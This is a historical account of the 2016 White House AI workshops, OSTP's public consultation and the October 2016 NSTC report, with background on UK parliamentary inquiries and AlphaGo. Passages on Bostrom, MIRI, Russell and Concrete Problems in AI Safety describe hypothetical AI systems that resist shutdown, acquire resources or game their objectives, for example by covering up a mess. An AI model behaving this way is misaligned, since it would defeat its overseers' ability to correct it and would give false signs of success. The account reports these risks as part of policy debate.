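# The Obama White House's 2016 AI workshops and reports and the UK parliamentary AI inquiries of 2016–2017

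## AI policy in Washington and London before spring 2016

In 2016, President Barack Obama's administration held a series of public workshops on artificial intelligence (AI), invited public comments, and published reports on AI policy, research and jobs. In the United Kingdom, a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI the same year, and a House of Lords committee opened one on AI in 2017. Much of this work concerned technology that companies were already selling or testing, such as self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants. Officials and legislators also faced a more speculative question that some scientists, philosophers and business figures had recently raised in public, which was whether AI far more capable than any then in existence could cause catastrophic harm.

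### Who advises and who scrutinises

The American work came out of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small office within the Executive Office of the President. Congress created it by statute in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the previous arrangements for scientific advice. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), a briefing for Congress, lists the director's duties under that law as advising the president on science and technology, judging the quality of the federal research effort, and helping the White House budget office review agencies' proposed research spending. OSTP has most power over the budget, but even there its power is limited. It writes a joint memorandum on research priorities with the budget office, which agencies use when drawing up their plans. OSTP does not review those plans before the agencies submit them, and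 the president, the budget director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

The office has few employees of its own. Its payroll peaked at 36 full-time posts in the mid-1990s, according to Blevins, and Congress cut its funding by almost a third in fiscal year 2012. It fills much of the shortfall with staff on loan from agencies and universities, and with fellows often paid by outside bodies. Together, these loaned staff and fellows grew from about 30 at the start of Obama's presidency to about 70 at the end.

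The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton established in November 1993, is responsible for coordination between agencies. The White House's *Executive Order 12881* made the president its chairman and gave seats to the vice president and the secretaries of commerce, defence, energy and state, among others. But Blevins found that it rarely meets with the president or Cabinet members present, and that OSTP staff conduct its business with agency officials through committees and subcommittees. The council has no appropriation, so the participating agencies pay its running costs. John Holdren, Obama's OSTP director, also managed the council, so accounts of 2016 use the names OSTP and NSTC almost interchangeably.

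An NSTC report therefore has the backing of the agencies' officials but little force over the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2016), published that April, recorded some experts' view that the council had insufficient authority over the agencies it was supposed to coordinate. If a report recommended that a department write new safety rules, the department could decline.

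British select committees are cross-party groups of members of the Commons or the Lords, and are not part of the government. Ministers and others on the government payroll cannot sit on them, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. A committee usually opens an inquiry by publishing terms of reference and inviting anyone to submit written evidence. It then questions selected witnesses at hearings and publishes a report with recommendations. Chairs try to get every member to endorse the report, because a divided committee is less likely to win support across the parties.

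According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, Commons committees mostly follow a particular government department and last for a whole parliament, while Lords committees take up specialist subjects. The Lords can also appoint a special inquiry committee to study one current issue and finish within a year. The AI inquiries followed this pattern. The Commons Science and Technology Committee, a standing body that covers many other subjects, took on robotics and AI, while the Lords appointed a committee for AI alone.

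Select committees can "send for persons, papers and records", but they cannot use this power to compel ministers, MPs or peers. The Institute for Government notes that it is generally accepted that they have no power to enforce it against anyone else. Most witnesses come anyway because refusing looks bad. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* recounts a well-known exception, in which Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, declined to give evidence to a Commons inquiry into "fake news".

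Select committee recommendations do not bind the government, but UK Parliament describes an undertaking to respond to them within two months where possible. The Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Select Committee?* overstates this by calling the reply a legal obligation. Replies can be late. According to Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*, an MP complained in the Commons in June 2026 that the health department's reply to a committee report was already two months overdue.

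The office that runs a workshop series chooses the subject, partners and speakers, then writes its own account of what should happen, and no one is cross-examined. A parliamentary inquiry produces a public record of evidence, exposes ministers to questions from people who do not work for them, and ends in a published exchange between the committee and the government. The committee has no part in carrying out its recommendations, whereas OSTP staff, despite their weak formal powers, worked every week with the agencies that would have to act.

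### Narrow AI, general AI and the problem of control

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) separates narrow AI from general AI, a distinction that recurs throughout the debate. Narrow AI addresses a specific application, such as translation or image recognition. A narrow route-planning program, however good, cannot draft a letter. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had built in 2016, would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A single program might, for example, learn to practise law, run a chemistry laboratory and organise a house move, each about as well as a competent adult.

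In this report, "long-term risk" means possible large-scale harm from AI much more capable than the systems of 2016, up to human extinction or loss of control. One example is a general AI that manages power grids and financial markets and that its operators can no longer overrule or switch off. The term does not cover a hiring program that marks down women, though that is also a serious problem.

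Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to shorten its waiting list, and the system cancels the referrals of the patients who are hardest to treat. This shortens the list but makes the hospital worse. With narrow AI, somebody will probably notice and change the instruction. The fear about general AI is that people might notice too late, or that the system might resist the change because a new instruction would interfere with the old one.

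The way engineers build modern AI makes this harder. To build the "expert systems" of earlier decades, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into code, where anyone could read them. In machine learning, an engineer picks a mathematical model with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters, and an objective function, which is a formula for scoring the results. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score on past examples, and the engineer then checks the model on examples held back from training. The National Science and Technology Council pointed out that every step of the finished procedure is open to inspection, but there may be too much of it for a person to interpret.

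### How AI reached officials' desks

The National Science and Technology Council dated the rapid improvement in machine learning to around 2010 and attributed it to three causes that reinforced one another: more data, better learning methods and faster computers. As an example, it cited a standard image-recognition contest in which the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

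The White House turned its attention to data before AI. In January 2014 Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large data sets. The White House's *Big Data and Privacy Working Group Review* (2014) reports that the group consulted advertisers and civil rights groups, among others, while the president's council of outside science advisers ran a parallel study of the technology. According to a blog post from that May, *EEOC's Next Step in Preserving Values* (2014), the reviewers also held three workshops with universities and research institutes, a format OSTP later used for AI.

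PBS's *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans* (2014) reported the reviewers' warning that large data sets could be used to discriminate against people in housing and employment, and that federal law had not kept up. A further White House report in February 2015 looked at companies that charge different customers different prices. In *White House Report on "Big Data" Explores Price Discrimination, Opaque Decisionmaking* (2015), the privacy group EPIC welcomed that report's call for more transparency. EPIC had pressed for "algorithmic transparency" the year before. When the National Science and Technology Council later addressed fairness and accountability in AI, its members described the concerns as the same ones that the 2014 reports had raised.

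Driverless cars presented a more practical problem, since governments had to decide whether to allow them on the roads. They had done surprisingly well in contests run in the 2000s by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and by the mid-2010s several companies were testing them in traffic. The British government published a review of the relevant law in February 2015 and a code of practice for testing that July. In January 2016 the US transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, announced that the president's budget would propose nearly $4 billion over ten years for automated vehicles.

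People worried about jobs could cite a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning specialists judged 70 occupations by hand. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The figure describes what machines might be technically able to do over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, but newspapers often wrongly repeated it as a forecast of unemployment.

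In London, policy focused mainly on industrial growth. From 2012 the government promoted "eight great technologies" in which it thought Britain could lead, including big data and "robotics and autonomous systems". David Willetts, the science minister, made the case for them in a January 2013 pamphlet, and a national robotics strategy followed in 2014. Parliament had also begun to consider ethics by February 2016, when the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a council of data ethics in a report on big data.

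None of this dealt with long-term risk, which reached a general audience mainly through *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. He argued that a system can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so there is no reason to expect a very clever machine to be benevolent. He also argued that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a machine with a badly chosen goal could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. He concluded that researchers should work out how to control such a system before anyone builds it, because there might be no second attempt.

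The case relied on reasoning about systems that did not exist, and many AI researchers thought it premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared such concern in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Early work on controlling general AI may be wasted if the technology is centuries away, but starting late is the worse mistake if it could arrive within decades and control is hard.

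In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in terms that people on both sides of the debate over AI risk could accept. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not predict catastrophe. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. Musk gave $10 million for such research the same month. An accompanying paper listed research topics ranging from the law on driverless cars and the effects of automation on employment to the control of systems more capable than people. The paper was useful to officials because it listed long-term risk alongside problems they already considered their responsibility.

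### AlphaGo

DeepMind's program for the board game Go was the field's most public success. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The rules are simple, but the number of possible games is very large. If a player has about *b* legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about *d* turns, there are roughly *b* to the power *d* possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives *b* and *d* as 35 and 80 for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. The number of possible games therefore has about 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go.

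No computer can search chess or Go to the end. Chess programs instead look a limited number of moves ahead and then apply a formula that estimates who is winning. Nobody had found a good formula for Go, because the value of a stone depends on patterns across the whole board that may not resolve for a hundred moves. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs evaluated a position by playing thousands of semi-random games from it, and they reached the level of a strong amateur.

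AlphaGo used neural networks, machine-learning models made of many layers of simple connected units, for both parts of the problem. The team first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on an internet server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with a previous best of 44 percent. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. They also trained a "value network" to estimate the winner from a given position. They used another 30 million positions for this, each from a separate game of self-play, because a network trained on successive positions from the same games had memorised the outcomes.

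During a match a search procedure brought the networks together. At each step of its lookahead the program followed the move with the highest total of two quantities:

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the lines already explored through that move, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high *P* early, but keeps trying them only if the results are good. To judge the position at the end of a line, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the outcome of one fast simulated game. It then played the move that the search had tried most often.

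Silver and colleagues reported in the 28 January 2016 issue of *Nature* that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it had also beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan was well below the best players in Asia, so the result left doubt about whether AlphaGo could beat them.

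The match against Lee Sedol removed it. Lee, a South Korean with 18 world titles, played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 for a $1 million prize. Hassabis (2016) recorded the results in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* as the match went on. AlphaGo secured the match by winning the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March. Lee won the fourth on 13 March after a brilliant 78th move, and AlphaGo won the last. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, more than 200 million people watched.

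AlphaGo was narrow AI that could only play Go, so its victory was no direct evidence about machines that might escape human control. But many experts had expected this result to take another decade, and the win showed that they could underestimate the pace of progress, which mattered to people worried about long-term risk. AlphaGo's makers have claimed more for the match over time. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) dates the modern era of AI from it. The Washington workshops and the Commons inquiry both began that spring, but the timing does not establish whether the match influenced either.

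## The four White House workshops and the public consultation, May to July 2016

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a computer scientist serving as deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced four public workshops on AI and a new subcommittee of officials to follow the technology. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduces most of his announcement. Felten wrote that AI had advanced slowly for years before a run of breakthroughs gave it momentum, and he expected benefits in medicine, teaching and transport. He also named risks to jobs and safety, and warned that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" while people were increasingly relying on them to give advice and run machinery. He mentioned general AI in only one sentence, observing that existing systems had nothing like humans' adaptable intelligence.

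A university or non-profit co-hosted each workshop, and the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president, took part in two. Felten wanted the discussions to feed into a public report, which appeared that October. By then the NSTC counted five workshops, because OSTP had added one at Stanford in June.

The new body, the NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, first met the week after the announcement. Its members were to track advances in AI in government, in companies and abroad, and to help coordinate federal agencies' work on AI. Felten also wanted the members, who would advise on the risks of AI, to increase the government's own use of it before Obama left office in January 2017, for instance through pilot projects in health, criminal justice and the environment.

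### Seattle: law and governance

The University of Washington's law school and its Tech Policy Lab co-hosted the first workshop on the afternoon of 24 May. Boyle (2016), in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*, reported a full auditorium. The speakers were mostly law professors, computer scientists and White House officials. They included R. David Edelman, Obama's special assistant for economic and technology policy (University of Washington, *UW to host first of four White House public workshops*, 2016).

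According to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016), the central question was whether the government should regulate AI. Felten said the government was "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI" but needed to keep the technology safe and predictable as it improved. Ryan Calo, a law professor who helped organise the day, wanted the government to rely on coordination between agencies and on its power as a large buyer. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought it was far too early to discuss regulation because machine learning still depended almost wholly on human effort and generally worked well only on well-defined problems such as board games and highway driving. He was more worried about delay, saying that hospital errors were the third-leading cause of death in the United States and that AI could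 help prevent them.

Much of the rest of the discussion concerned blame. Etzioni told the audience that "my robot did it" was no excuse. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School also held people responsible, arguing that they used such tools to oppress others in finance, criminal justice and education. One panel discussed a program that predicted which offenders would commit further crimes and appeared to be racially biased. Several academics proposed making those who collect large data sets and use AI "information fiduciaries", with legal duties of good faith like those a lawyer owes a client. A developer who trained a system on poor data might then be held responsible for the result. Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina suggested that each driverless car company should make a public case that its vehicles were safe, and then monitor them for as long as they were in use.

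General AI came up mainly as something to deal with later. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, wrote that Etzioni opened by arguing that there was ample time to do so, and that this set the tone for the day. When an audience member pressed him, he accepted that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the university, added that learning systems often fail differently from people, which makes their behaviour outside the laboratory hard to predict. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had reason to notice any interest in long-term risk, so her account of how little there was is good evidence.

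### Washington: AI for social good

The second workshop, on 7 June, was about useful applications of AI. OSTP held it with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and the Computing Community Consortium, which helps academic computer scientists plan research. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Wright, 2016) names two keynote speakers: Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Lynn Overmann, an OSTP adviser who spoke on criminal justice. Other talks ranged from surgery in military hospitals to using social media to track public health.

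*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017) groups the proceedings under cities, sustainability, health and public welfare. One of its main examples is a traffic-signal system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Most signals follow a fixed timetable based on average traffic, but this system detected approaching vehicles and divided up the green time as they arrived. In its first trial it cut journey times by 25 percent, waiting times by more than 40 percent and emissions by 21 percent. The city later had plans and money to add 150 junctions to the 50 already equipped. Another project used records of past attacks to predict where poachers would strike in African parks, then used game theory to plan the rangers' patrols.

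Stephen Smith, who led the work on the traffic system, told the workshop that his team had forgotten to account for pedestrians in an early version, Conn reported. This was a value alignment problem in narrow AI that the designers could see and correct.

Bias in data was the main worry of the day. Overmann and another White House official, Roy Austin, described the trouble they had with biased programs in policing and criminal justice. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, compared the problem to one in his research on bird migration. Volunteers look for birds where they expect to find them, and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so both sets of records reflect where people looked. Statisticians can model and correct for this bias if the observers went to enough different places, but Dietterich said nothing can be done if they hardly ever left their usual ones.

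In their report, Hager and colleagues accepted that shaping the long-term future was a legitimate aim of research and policy, but they thought the focus on future dangers drew attention away from the benefits. They called for lower standards for testing new AI and transport models so that cities could try them sooner. Terah Lyons, who worked on AI policy at OSTP, was one of the report's eleven authors.

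The additional event, at Stanford on 23 June, had a similar emphasis. It was part of a US government summit on entrepreneurship, and Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016) put the audience at more than 300. Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, asked how the government could bring everyone into the conversation. Members of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI described their forthcoming first report, on life in 2030, which concentrated on everyday uses of AI in cities, such as transport and public safety.

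### Pittsburgh: safety and control

Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the workshop on safety and control on 28 June. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers wrote that many technical leaders saw lack of confidence in the safety of AI as the main limit on its use. They focused on this problem rather than long-term risk, although long-term risk fitted this workshop's subject more obviously than the other three. An invitation posted by CPS-VO (2016), an online network for engineers of computer-controlled machinery, described the focus as "the technical challenges of safety and control".

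The organisers gave the example of a driverless car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night, where an engineer cannot list in advance everything the car might meet. If the car keeps learning after its release, it no longer quite matches the version the engineer tested. It may also have to deal with other companies' vehicles, which are learning too. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, adds the problem of getting a human driver's attention and handing back control. William Scherlis, the Carnegie Mellon professor who organised the event, wanted to build safety into the ordinary practice of AI engineering while that practice was still forming, "without too much compromise to functionality and learning capability".

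Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists 17 speakers in four sessions. In the first, officials from the National Security Council and from the research arms of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies joined a Carnegie Mellon roboticist to discuss applications and the safety they required. The second covered learning algorithms, including how to evaluate them and get them to explain their decisions, and the third covered mathematical models and reasoning. The fourth featured people who build or study complex machines, including Drew Bagnell of Uber and Brian Murray of the car-parts maker ZF. No session title refers to general AI, and none of the 17 speakers worked for an organisation devoted to long-term risk.

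Much of this work involves finding good reasons to trust a machine. One method is to test the system in many randomly chosen situations and count the failures, but rare failures may never appear. Another is to describe the system mathematically and prove that it can never enter an unsafe state, such as a car failing to brake for an obstacle. A proof covers every case within the description, including those nobody thought to test. But proofs get harder as systems grow, because each added part multiplies the number of possible behaviours. They also depend on the description being accurate, so a proof about braking is of little help if the car's camera system misclassifies the obstacle as a shadow.

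General AI featured more at a separate technical workshop that Carnegie Mellon ran on 27 June to prepare for the public one. The nine speakers included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control very advanced AI, were also in Pittsburgh for the workshop, according to its newsletter (MIRI, 2016).

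Amodei and Chris Olah had just led a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which several respondents to OSTP's consultation later cited. It sets out five ways in which a learning system can go wrong:

- It causes damage that its objective does not count, such as breaking things on its way to a goal.
- It finds a way to score well without doing the job. A cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of removing it.
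- It needs more supervision than people have time to give.
- It tries something dangerous in order to learn what will happen.
- It meets conditions unlike those of its training and carries on regardless.

All five can occur in narrow AI, and engineers can study them by experiment. They are also milder forms of some of the things that people concerned about general AI fear most.

One attendee took notes on anything related to the control of general AI and left out most of the routine talks. The notes therefore, if anything, overstate how much the subject came up, yet they record little discussion of it. Horvitz raised superintelligence in the opening session on 27 June, to some amusement, and said that scientists should engage with the experts who worried about it. Mallah argued that even a slight mismatch between a system's goals and human values could lead to a very bad outcome, but nobody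 asked him about it in the panel that followed. Amodei regarded the accidents people feared from general AI as extreme cases of ordinary ones. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that safety in current systems was the best place to start.

By the same account, the speakers worried most about a public backlash. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, feared that an accident within a year or two might halt research that could save many lives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council recalled that public opposition had kept genetically modified crops out of much of Europe. No panellist was willing to call for government regulation of AI designs. The panellists preferred official guidance and certification standards.

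Judging by its programme, the public workshop was almost entirely about engineering reliable systems. People disagreed about how much this engineering would help with general AI, and the written submissions that summer addressed that question more directly than the speakers had.

### New York: the next five to ten years

New York University's Information Law Institute co-hosted the last workshop on 7 July, with support from Google Open Research and Microsoft Research. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google led it. At the Seattle workshop, Crawford had called for accountability in systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and had argued that public institutions using AI would need staff who understood its limits and biases.

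According to the advance notice on Robohub, the organisers chose the themes of inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. They limited the discussion to the next five to ten years, which excluded general AI by most forecasts of the time. This limit was practical because a government can act on hiring software or medical records without first settling when machines will match people. Crawford and Whittaker continued the work by founding the AI Now Institute at the same university in 2017.

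### The request for information

OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 27 June. The public had until 22 July to respond, in no more than 2,000 words. OSTP listed eleven topics. The first four matched the workshops: law and governance, public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. Most of the others concerned research and training, including the largest gaps in AI research, universities' difficulty in keeping staff, and the data sets that would speed up progress. OSTP also asked whether prizes and advance purchase commitments could encourage useful applications, and under the last topic it invited any other relevant comments. It did not ask about general AI by name, so people who wanted to discuss it mostly did so under safety and control.

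OSTP received 161 responses and released them on 6 September. Felten and Lyons (2016) described the respondents as individuals, academics and researchers, non-profit organisations and industry. There were fewer respondents than responses because some people responded more than once. OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) prints the responses as they arrived, and one person sent three of the first seven. A student sent the same paragraph twice.

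The early responses varied widely. Chris Nicholson, head of the AI company Skymind, warned that driverless vehicles would affect 3.5 million American truckers and suggested that the government explore a basic income. A respondent signing as a "Concerned Truck Driver" wanted the research stopped. A software engineer asked for a replacement for the PDF format, which is hard for machines to read. Several private individuals alluded to films, and one asked whether anyone at the White House had seen *Terminator*. Because respondents chose themselves, the collection does not show what Americans in general thought. It is valuable for the longer submissions, in which companies, scientific societies and research groups explained their reasoning.

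### What the submissions argued about long-term risk

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects excerpts from the responses that dealt with safety or the long-term future. MIRI had taken a side in the debate and chose the excerpts, so they cannot show how common each view was. But it also quoted respondents who disagreed with it, some at length.

MIRI's submission warned that an AI system might pursue its given goal too well, and rejected the Hollywood scenario in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. It quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, who argued that when a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe a situation, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Nothing in the objective discourages this, and it may improve the score a little. For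 example, if a delivery company scored its planning software only on speed and fuel use, the best-scoring plan would have drivers never stop, because their rest is not part of the score.

Russell added Bostrom's point from *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. MIRI compared the difficulty to writing a tax code, where people with a strong incentive to find loopholes do find them. Legislators can count on some goodwill and common sense among taxpayers, but a machine might have neither and would act much faster.

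MIRI did not claim to know when such systems would arrive, and it argued that this uncertainty was a reason to start research at once on three questions. The first was how to write objectives that capture what people intend. The second was how to make systems pursue their objectives reliably, and MIRI noted that many techniques for proving ordinary software correct did not work on modern machine learning. The third was how to make mistakes survivable, for instance by designing a system that can be shut down and has no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

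Other respondents supported parts of the case:

- Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four research topics that it considered ready to start. Two of them, the supervision of systems that get little feedback and the prevention of false shortcuts to a goal, were also in the Google paper.
- For the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre argued that people rely on so much unspoken knowledge that any formal statement of their values will leave something important out. He also thought that commercial investment would pass over research on safety and ethics, which therefore needed other funding.
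- Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, wanted public money so that researchers could work on value alignment early instead of reacting to serious problems afterwards.
- Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, recalled an estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good that an "ultraintelligent machine" might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes had been. Good had added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the effect might be a loss of that size.

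Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He thought that software copies of the brains of rich and powerful people might do even more harm.

The opposing submissions varied in quality. Tim Day, writing for a technology centre at the US Chamber of Commerce, dismissed fears of rogue AI because, he said, they assume machines can become sentient. MIRI and Russell had not assumed this, so his objection did not address their argument. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, objected that nobody could quantify the risk and that officials should not speak in alarming terms about something speculative. His warning about tone is fair, but the lack of a measurement is a weaker reason to ignore the risk, which may still be large. Hagemann also pointed out that private groups such as OpenAI were already working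 on the problem.

Some critics thought the talk itself did damage. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, complained that the media gave too much space to celebrities with no expertise. He thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. He also warned that people who overrated AI might use it carelessly, and could then turn against AI research when the results disappointed them. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wanted the government to actively dispel such fears. Its analyst Joshua New told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that removing the stigma from AI was the most important thing the government could do.

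AAAI made the most substantial case. It stated that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that successes on narrow problems, such as AlphaGo's, had misled people into thinking that machines had general intelligence. This is compatible with MIRI's claim that experts largely expected AI to surpass human reasoning eventually, since a researcher may expect that in the distant future and still find Bostrom's account unconvincing. AAAI still took safety seriously. It called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build ethical principles into machines.

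Respondents disagreed mainly over whether general AI would need a different kind of safety work. AAAI held that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so researchers could learn from established safety engineering. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher who sent in a separate response, thought computer security was a better comparison because a powerful system pursuing a goal, unlike a bridge, might in effect search for ways around its constraints. He argued that the usual machine learning method of building something and seeing what happens would be unsafe for such a system, and that researchers should develop a theory beforehand. In 2016 neither side could test its view on a system of that kind.

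They were closer on policy than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both wanted more research on safety, and MIRI joined the speakers in Seattle and Pittsburgh in advising against broad regulation. It argued that experts were too uncertain about the future of AI and that the technology could do a great deal of good in the meantime. For the long term, it asked only for incentives to cooperate, so that developers would not neglect safety in a race to finish first. Despite its scepticism, AAAI went further. It cited high-speed financial trading and asked the government to consider whether to limit the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

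## The report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", October 2016

The report that Felten had promised came out on 12 October 2016, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence wrote it. Felten chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices around the president. The Committee on Technology, the subcommittee's parent body, reviewed the text and agreed with it. Holdren and Megan Smith signed the covering letter.

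"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" draws on the workshops and on responses to OSTP's request for information. The National Science and Technology Council counted more than 2,000 people who attended the workshops in person. The report begins with a short history of AI and an explanation of machine learning. Later chapters cover public uses of AI, regulation, research and the workforce, fairness and safety, and international security. The main text is 39 pages long, with about one page on general AI.

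### The 23 recommendations

| Subject | Numbers | Who was to act | What they were to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit and data | 1–2 | Public and private institutions; federal agencies | Look for socially useful applications; release government data for training AI |
| AI inside government | 3–4 | Federal government; the AI subcommittee | Help agencies use AI in their work; share standards and good practice |
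| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Federal agencies; Department of Transportation | Give technical experts a senior role in rule-making; share safety data; automate air traffic management; keep adapting the rules for driverless vehicles and drones |
| Monitoring | 10–12 | The AI subcommittee; federal government; industry | Follow progress in AI at home and abroad, especially towards milestones |
| Research, workforce and jobs | 13–15 | Federal government; council subcommittees; the president's executive office | Give priority to basic and long-term research; study the supply and diversity of AI workers; publish a report on automation and jobs |
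| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Federal agencies; schools and universities; professional societies | Check that systems used in decisions about individuals are effective and fair; teach ethics; develop AI safety engineering |
| International affairs and security | 20–23 | Federal government and agencies | Plan international work on AI; cooperate on research; connect AI and cybersecurity planning; finish a policy on autonomous weapons |

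Nineteen of the 23 recommendations were for federal bodies to carry out. None called for a general AI law or a new regulator, and only the recommendation for a report on jobs had a deadline, which was the end of 2016.

The officials deliberately proposed a light approach to regulation. Most people who responded to OSTP had advised against broad regulation of AI, and the officials agreed that regulators should first check whether existing rules already covered a new risk. They also wanted regulators to consider the risks that AI might reduce, such as crashes caused by tired drivers, and to look for ways to lower the cost of compliance without making products less safe.

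Driverless cars were the report's main example. The United States had about one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover some 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Much of the difficulty lies in rare situations. For instance, a good driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, and a machine-learning system handles such a case more reliably if its training data include something similar. Airlines had ways of sharing data on incidents, but carmakers had no comparable system, and nobody consistently collected reports of near misses. The report's seventh recommendation was therefore that the transportation department work with companies and researchers on sharing more data.

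Agencies also differed greatly in their ability to use AI. The National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor had $14 million. Yet the Department of Labor had an obvious use for AI in job training. The Pentagon's research agency had sponsored a "digital tutor" that trained Navy recruits to run computer systems, and in an evaluation its students often outperformed staff with seven to ten years' experience. The officials suggested creating new agencies to fund ambitious research of this kind in fields such as education.

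The report used an example from Moritz Hardt, a machine-learning researcher, to show that software can discriminate without anybody intending it. Suppose a company trains a program to detect false names on its website. The program may learn that a first name nobody else uses is probably invented. Members of a small ethnic group with its own names will then look suspicious more often than other people, even if the data represent the population accurately and the programmers have no prejudice. To address this concern, the report recommended that federal agencies test the systems they used in important decisions about individuals, and review the terms on which they gave states and cities money for such systems.

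### The reasoning on general AI

The Committee on Technology saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress. Each application seemed to need its own methods. The committee endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In their letter, Holdren and Smith called it very unlikely within 20 years.

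In support, the committee recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The committee also warned against assuming that a machine that succeeded at one task was close to having much broader abilities.

The report's other evidence gave less support for a long timeline. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as anywhere from 2030 to centuries away, which is hard to reconcile with a consensus on "at least decades". A later chapter cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which 80 percent of respondents expected human-level AI eventually and half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The 20 years in the letter ended in 2036, but someone who gives even odds by 2040 would not usually call human-level AI by 2036 very unlikely. The survey was also weak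 evidence, because Müller and Bostrom had found some respondents through conferences on general AI, whose participants may have expected human-level AI sooner than most researchers did.

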